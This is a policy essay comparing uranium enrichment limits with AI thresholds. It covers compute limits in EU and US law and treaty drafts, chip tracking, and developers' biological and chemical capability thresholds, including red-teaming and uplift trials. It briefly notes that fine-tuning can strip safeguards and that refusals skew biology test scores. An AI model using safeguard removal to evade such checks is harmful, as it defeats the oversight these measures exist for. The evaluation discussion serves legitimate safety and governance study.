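Uranium enriched above the 20% line also has civilian uses. Hospitals use a radioactive isotope that comes from molybdenum-99, which reactors make by irradiating uranium targets. *Future Supply of Medical Radioisotopes for the UK Report 2014* (2015) found that most of the reactors producing molybdenum-99 still used HEU for both targets and fuel. All the producing countries had agreed to switch to LEU targets, and a 2012 US law was to restrict exports of HEU for this purpose by 2020.

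Since the change, producers need about five times as much uranium to make the same amount of molybdenum-99, and they create about 25 times as much plutonium-239. They agreed to the change anyway, largely to reduce the risk of proliferation. So the line fits civilian use partly because governments saw a peaceful use on the wrong side of it and acted to move that use to the other side.

Naval reactors are harder to move away from HEU. They are a military but non-explosive use of uranium, and they exist on both sides of the line. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) compares computer models of submarine reactor cores, three of them at 97.3% enrichment and the others at 7% and 20%. French and Chinese naval reactors reportedly run at close to 7%. In the models, the 20% core lasts as long as the 97.3% cores but contains almost a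 tonne of uranium, compared with 109 to 179 kg. The 7% core has a much shorter life. A navy can apparently do without HEU if it accepts a heavier core or more frequent refuelling, but one that prefers HEU has a non-explosive reason to hold uranium that could also be used in a bomb.

### Iran's three levels

Iran's nuclear programme has tested the line at three levels of enrichment. The 2015 agreement with Iran, now defunct, capped enrichment at 3.67%, which is typical of power-reactor fuel. Iran had already begun enriching to nearly 20% in 2010, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Research reactors do run on such fuel, so other governments could doubt this explanation but not dismiss it. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* describes Iran's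 enrichment as far above what civilian applications need.

That stock contains about 265 kg of U-235, which would be enough for ten weapons at the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kg each. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, also estimated up to ten bombs but stressed that this did not mean Iran had one.

Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of Grossi's latest report, recounts that the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Enrichment to 60% was not the basis for the finding, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, but outsiders read the 60% figure as evidence of intent.

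Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the UN reimposed sanctions. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

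By 13 November 2026, inspectors still could not say where the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was. They had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the 2025 strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, adds that they have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attack. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material, but this is not a finding that it has. Iran denies seeking a bomb and argues that it need not accept full monitoring under the threat of American attack.

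### Why governments keep the line

Throughout, Iran and its opponents have had little reason to argue over the number itself, because both sides start from a stock that inspectors had weighed and measured. They disagree about what the uranium is for and what Iran owes the inspectors, much as Röhrlich says of proliferation crises in general.

The line also makes some activities hard to explain as civilian. Lilienthal's board reasoned in 1946 that if only an international authority could legally mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light", and nobody would have to prove what its owner meant to do with the ore. An enrichment limit gives a weaker warning, because highly enriched uranium has legitimate users. Still, a country has few civilian reasons to enrich uranium to 60%, whereas having uranium at 4% needs no special explanation.

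Finally, the line gives other countries time to respond, because few countries have the plants to enrich permitted fuel further. Kemp and colleagues worry that HALEU could remove this delay. If it can be used in a bomb without further enrichment, a country could hold bomb material while staying within the rules, and other countries would get no warning. They write that such countries would be "only days away from a bomb", a phrase the American Nuclear Society calls inflammatory and unsupported. That timeline is only right if the country has already worked out how to build the weapon. But the worry is sound, because a badly placed limit may give other countries very little time.

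### Five tests for an AI line

Uranium's line is useful despite its exceptions, so an AI counterpart need not be perfect either. The nuclear cases suggest five tests for one.

1. Outsiders must be able to measure the property, as they can with enrichment. For AI, a developer's own judgement that a model is safe would not be enough, and neither would a score that changes with whoever runs the test.

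2. Most civilian uses must fall below the line, and weapon uses above it. A few exceptions are tolerable, especially if users can switch to something below the line at a bearable cost, as the makers of medical isotopes agreed to do. Reactor-grade plutonium fails this test because the material that ordinary power stations produce is itself usable in bombs.

3. Much effort must remain for whoever starts from the permitted side. This remaining effort, the work of turning the permitted form into the dangerous one, depends on who has the material. The scientists who qualified denaturing in 1946 allowed for this when they asked whether separation plants already existed.

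4. Somebody must be able to detect a crossing in time to act, which is why the IAEA ties the pace of its inspections to conversion time. Detection also depends on access, which a government can withdraw. Iran's uranium is as measurable as ever, but since June 2025 inspectors have been unable to reach the stockpile and measure it.

5. The line must stay valid as the technology improves, or someone must have the authority to move it. Lilienthal's board expected its boundary between safe and dangerous work to shift, and wrote that no control agency deserved confidence unless it could keep re-examining it. Kemp and colleagues give a modern reason: tools for designing weapons have spread, so material that once seemed marginal deserves more protection. The 20% limit has nevertheless stood for decades, partly because U-235 itself does not change. An AI line would have to cope with faster changes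 in both the models and what people can do with them.

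## Training compute as the measured quantity

Training compute is the nearest thing AI has to an enrichment percentage. It is a single number, so legislators can write a threshold for it into law. Developers can estimate it before a model exists because they decide the model's size and the amount of training text in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a regulator can therefore ask for an audit before the training run starts, and that developers whose runs stay below the threshold face a lighter burden. Large runs also need thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, which may give governments a way to control who carries out such runs.

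### How developers calculate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how companies should work out the figure for EU law. For a common type of language model, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 comes from the work done on each token. The computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights.

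The European Commission (2025) annex gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another example has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model took more compute because training compute measures the work that went into training, not the size of the model. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

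Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved in practice. The Commission's example is a model that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, a widely used Nvidia design. At 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

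Deciding which compute to count is partly a matter of judgement. The Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and research that only added to the staff's knowledge. The Commission allows the estimate to be off by 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could be slightly above the threshold without breaking the rules.

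A 30% error matters little when the thresholds are powers of ten. A bigger difference from uranium is that compute is a fact about a model's history. An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment from a sample alone, but someone with a copy of a model's weights can only count the parameters and can't tell how many tokens the model was trained on. An outsider therefore has to rely on the developer's records or on records of what the chips were doing.

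Governments have so far relied on developers to report their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical way to check the reported figures or confirm that developers had disclosed all the relevant runs. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter in which three civil-society groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute. Training compute therefore only half meets the first of the five tests, because it is measurable, but mostly by the company with an interest in the result.

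### Thresholds in law

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can exempt a model from these duties if the developer persuades it that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and it can impose the same duties on a capable model below the threshold.

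These rules are in force. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025 and have faced possible fines since August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the delay does not cover these duties.

US President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters with fast networking and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

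That same month, the outgoing administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Open-weight models were exempt. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. California then used 10^26 in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, acknowledges that a threshold is a compromise, because it has to be set at some point even though most risks vary continuously.

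### Caps in treaty drafts

Governments use compute thresholds to decide which developers must give them information or take extra care. Some campaigners and researchers want to go further and ban training above a limit, which would bring the role of compute closer to that of enrichment. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains an early treaty text built on such a ban.

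A more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low.

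Their draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. On the Commission's assumptions about speed, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the chip limit works well with the 10^24 limit. But they would need only two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a small private cluster could carry out runs that require approval without getting it.

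*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which specify compute limits. The four are the MIRI draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' later *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Status in late 2026 |
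|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, testing and security duties | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence models | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| US export rule on weights | 10^26 | Export licence for closed weights | Rescinded |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety plans and incident reports | In effect since January 2026 |
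| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban, with approval needed from 10^22 | Proposal |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | Ban | Proposal |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | Ban, with a licence needed from 10^25 | Proposal |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Ban, with a licence needed from 10^25 | Proposal |

The compute thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Different views of the risk account for some of that difference, but a gap that wide would be hard to explain if anyone knew what level of compute was dangerous. By contrast, Kemp and colleagues disagree with their critics over whether the uranium limit should be 12% or 20%, and both sides can base their arguments on the same physics.

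### What the number leaves out

Training compute does not show what a model is for. A developer could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that is unusually good at translation or one that is unusually good at finding security holes. The lower American threshold for biological models reflects this. Its drafters evidently thought that a model trained on DNA could be worrying at a thousandth of the compute, so they added a condition about the training data. A government could add similar conditions for other subjects, but it would then have to judge content as well as count operations.

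Measured training compute can also be low for a model that gets much of its ability from a larger one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's skill for a fraction of the compute. Suppose the larger model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller one took 10^24. The European Commission doesn't require the developer to count the larger model's training, so the total is 10^24 FLOP plus the compute used to generate any private training data. The definition in *Keep the Future Human* counts the training of both models, so the total would be 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP.

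Counting both models' training compute better serves the purpose of a safety rule, because the larger model's training contributed to the smaller model's abilities. But it is harder to apply, because a company that distils a competitor's model through its public service may not know how much compute the competitor used, and the competitor may not want to disclose it.

Fine-tuning creates a similar gap. According to the Commission, someone who modifies an existing general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is over 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes. But the fine-tuning that removes safeguards, which Klyman and Piliero warn about, would use far less compute than that. If a short fine-tuning run can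 turn a permitted model into a dangerous one, the compute threshold leaves almost no remaining effort between the two.

Training compute also leaves out the compute used after training. A model can often answer harder questions if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) found that the thresholds in the EU Act and the revoked American order do not account for this. It suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when answering. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the trade-off is real, and developers have relied on it heavily since 2024.

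A limit on use is possible in principle. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap of 10^20 operations per second for running a model, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Such a limit might apply to the largest deployments, but it would do little about a person who lets one model work on one problem for a week. Ansari found that none of the 20 controls on use he assessed would be adequate against a capable state running its own models.

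Despite these objections, most of the researchers Ansari reviews, including several critics, accept compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, which is also how Amodei would use it. They object to treating it as a measure of danger in itself.

### How fast the line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. They improve the model's design, clean up the data, or choose a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. A fixed limit on compute therefore allows more ability each year.

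Ho and colleagues (2024), cited in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That means it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Amodei guessed a factor of about four a year. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same pace.

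Suppose, then, that an ability needs 10^26 FLOP today and that the requirement falls either three or six times a year:

| Time from now | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, a developer could match the original model with between a 27th and a 216th of the compute. At the slower rate, the compute required would fall below the EU's threshold in a little over two years and below the limit in MIRI's proposed ban in a little over four. At the faster rate, it would fall below the EU's threshold in about 15 months and below MIRI's limit in about two and a half years. The Commission's 30% margin of error equals about three months of progress at the slower rate.

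Some models released in 2025 seem to have come near the frontier with less training compute than the EU threshold. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B among the near-frontier models of the time, and put their training compute at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither figure is more than about a twentieth of 10^26 FLOP.

Uranium has no equivalent of this drift. Training compute is more like separative work than like enrichment, because it measures the effort that went in. For uranium, arithmetic ties that effort to the enrichment, and better centrifuges save electricity without reducing the units of separative work needed. AI researchers can find ways to get the same result with fewer operations, so a given number of operations stops corresponding to a given result.

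Better training algorithms could let AI keep improving below a compute limit. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on these algorithms as well as the training runs themselves. Governments would then have to monitor what researchers are working on, which is much harder than counting chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* instead proposes a panel of experts that would regularly revise the limit.

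The EU can also revise its threshold, and Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. So far the political pressure has mostly been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies. A little over eight months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were about to pass 10^25 and that the Commission had still not committed to a change. Ansari's survey shows 10^25 still in force in September 2026.

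Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The EU wants to identify models that match the most advanced ones, so its threshold has to rise with frontier training compute, which doubles about every six months according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A threshold for mass harm has to track the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, so it has to fall as reaching that level takes less compute. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes, and the commercial interests involved all favour raising it.

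Earlier export controls on computers followed the same pattern. In the 1990s, the United States limited exports of fast computers, partly to keep other countries from using them to design nuclear weapons. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996, the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China was 7,000. Successive administrations raised it as ordinary commercial machines caught up, and by 2002 it was 190,000, about 27 times as high. The calculations needed to design a bomb had not grown to match. The government raised the limit because it could not reasonably stop companies from selling what was becoming standard equipment. In 2006, it also replaced the unit.

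### Whether chips can play the part of uranium

Controls on enrichment work partly because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without uranium or plutonium. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, add that these materials leave measurable traces, while AI is essentially software. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that nobody else can get without them. They argue that AI has no such input.

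Horowitz and Kahn accept that advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to uranium. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China despite export controls. Horowitz and Kahn also expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable chips, because the controls give them a reason to. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the number of chips that anyone needs.

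Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same supply chain. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. With so few factories, they think an international authority could track every new AI chip from the production line to a monitored building, and halt production if it had to. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complicated. They expect production to stay this concentrated for some years.

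The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Horowitz and Kahn call the concentration temporary, and Koopmanschap and Barten claim only that it will last through the coming years. Horowitz and Kahn also grant that export controls buy time, which is much of what the uranium line does. The smuggling is evidence against the current controls, under which chips go to thousands of private buyers. It is weaker evidence against a system that tracked each chip, though no government has tried one and its costs could be considerable.

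Chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium because they are production equipment, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Running a copy of the trained weights takes far fewer chips than training them, so control over chips restricts who can produce a powerful model much more than who can have one.

Chips made before tracking began are a further difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder could be traced, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. According to one analysis they rely on, satellites can reliably find a data centre of about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 looks much like a hotel or a supermarket from above.

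This gets worse as the compute needed for a given ability falls. A hidden centre with 1,000 H100s, working at the speed the Commission assumes, would need more than six years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. After three years of progress, it would need about three months to train a model of the same ability at the slower rate of progress, or 11 days at the faster rate.

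## Biological and chemical capability thresholds

Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, so the leading developers also test directly for dangerous abilities. In biology and chemistry, they define their thresholds by how much a model helps someone to make a weapon, whom it helps and whether the weapon is already known. Each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them.

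### How developers word the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and compares the model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

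OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development and promises to halt further work until it has specified adequate ones. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. The April 2025 version still applied in late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

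Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested the model, defines CB-1 as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential, and deploy them. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. A well-resourced team could then do all the work, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

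| Threshold | Who gets help | Kind of threat | Help that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic technical background | Known | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Novel, or also regulated if the model works alone | Enough to develop the threat |
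| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams without a world-leading specialist | Novel | Replacing the specialist |

None of the four definitions includes a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that "High" could mean a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them. The word "significantly" in CB-1 is ambiguous in the same way. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a nuclear treaty that banned "significantly enriched" uranium without specifying a percentage.

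OpenAI's threshold is better drafted because it uses a fixed 2021 baseline. If testers instead compared each new model with current tools, which would include last year's models, every model might seem to add little even as the total help available to a novice kept growing.

Anthropic has changed its upper threshold. In March 2025, it added a threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a later wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". On 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced this with the current wording about substituting for specialists, and described the change as a clarification.

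### Where developers have placed recent models

Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted users and sells the same model to the public, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. In June 2026, it concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It expects that the model, without safeguards, could speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. It also thinks the model may be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

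The finding therefore depends on the difference between helping experts and replacing them. Mythos 5 would probably have been harder to place below the threshold under the earlier wording, which covered helping expert-backed teams. Anthropic changed the wording two weeks before applying it. That timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to fit the model, and the new wording is more specific about what would count, but outsiders have reason to distrust a limit that a company can rewrite so late.

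Later models have received the same classifications. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September reached the same judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 is the only one of these models for which Anthropic described the uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons as limited. OpenAI treats all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High, including the cheapest. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is also High rather than Critical.

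So the lower threshold no longer separates one frontier model from another, and companies sell models above it to the public, with safeguards. It works more like the compute threshold in EU law, which triggers extra duties, than a limit that models must stay under.

OpenAI can also rate a model High without anyone having measured the uplift. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High. OpenAI then gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice. Anthropic likewise says it would class Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The IAEA is similarly cautious in setting its significant quantities, but its inspectors apply them to uranium they have weighed.

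### Question sets

The easiest way to test a model is to ask it questions. On a virology test that includes images, human experts average 22% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average as notable, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 had already passed that mark with 47%. The scores show that both models have extensive virology knowledge, but not at what score a model becomes dangerous.

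Scores can also fall as models improve. In a longer test, models must plan a complex piece of laboratory work, and Anthropic counts any score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the two tasks, while the weaker Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic attributes the lower score to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which leave out small steps that earn marks, and does not believe the model is less able. That is plausible, but it means Anthropic had to rely on its judgement about why the model scored below the threshold instead of on the threshold itself.

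Refusals distort the results even more. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that, on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that a model might be withholding. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as an indication of High capability.

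Two copies of the same weights thus differ by 15 percentage points, and GPT-Rosalind-6 is above or below the mark depending on how the testers count refusals. Small differences in set-up also affect scores. On the same day, OpenAI lowered one of Astra's published biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the testers had given web search to Astra but not to the models they compared it with.

### Expert red-teaming

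In red-teaming, developers also hire specialists to seek dangerous help from a model and judge how good it is. For Mythos 5, the specialists mostly used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse such requests. Two biologists rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist. Chemists rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas. But the reviewers also found invented citations, overoptimistic plans and estimates of the same quantity that varied between occasions. The model often identified a flaw in a plan but continued with it anyway.

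These judgements come closer to measuring what CB-2 describes than a quiz does, but they vary with the tester. Anthropic found that elicitation, or getting the best scientific work out of the model, takes expertise in both the science and the use of language models. A tester who is poor at it will make the model look safer than it is, so a low rating may reflect the tester's limits as much as the model's.

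Red-teaming is also hard for outsiders to repeat. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. An auditor could check records of compute use, but an expert's impression of a model is hard to verify without hiring another expert.

### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how they do. Most such trials assess only written plans. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites one in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus.

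Anthropic's own trials of Mythos 5 were also on paper, and small. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model while three had only the internet, and the group with the model did significantly better. In another trial, five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

The result that most strongly suggested CB-2 came from an exercise in protecting crops. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic infers that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage.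 However, with only six teams, the ranking could be due to luck, and nobody ran the same contest without the model to check that the specialists would have won.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

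The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. None of the individual tasks showed a statistically significant difference either, although the group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five. The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models also got further through most tasks and had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

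Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimate that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so access could reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, leave it unchanged, or more than double it. They estimate a probability of about 86% that access helps at all.

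The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from that summer's models, but it had little power to detect a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core sequence. The rates they observed were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If High meant that a novice became twice as likely to succeed, the trial could not establish whether these models had reached it.

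The participants' behaviour helps explain the weak result. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because video teaches handling skills better. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and novices would have struggled to notice. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to check. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

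This evidence does not establish what 2026 models can do for a novice. These models have more biological knowledge and make fewer mistakes, and their users have had another year of practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. But the gap they found between test scores and laboratory results is a reason to be cautious about high scores today. CSIS, writing after July 2026, still relied on this trial for its evidence on novices in a laboratory. Anthropic's newer trials of Mythos 5 used trained scientists and produced only designs and plans, which nobody tested in practice.

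### Whether medicine can stay below the line

A good line permits most peaceful work, which is difficult in biology. The core tasks in the laboratory trial use ordinary biomedical skills, and the harmless virus that participants tried to make is a type used in gene therapy. Vaccine developers also grow cells, assemble DNA and produce viruses. Diagnostic work probably overlaps less, since it involves detecting pathogens rather than making them. The models gave the clearest help with cell culture, one of the most widely used of these skills. A government that banned any model able to help a beginner in the laboratory would also take that help away from students and technicians.

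Drug companies, including Amgen and Moderna, are already buying OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind models, which are above the threshold. OpenAI tested version 5.5 on medicinal chemistry and laboratory protocols, and rated it High. The company vets these customers and has the models refuse requests for help making weapons, so it relies on controlling use rather than selling drug developers a less capable model.

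Dividing novel threats from known ones doesn't solve this, because most research is meant to find something new. Two of Anthropic's main pieces of evidence that Mythos 5 was close to CB-2 came from agricultural and medical work. One was the crop exercise. The other was a task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, in which the model had to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, an ability that could lead to better treatments.

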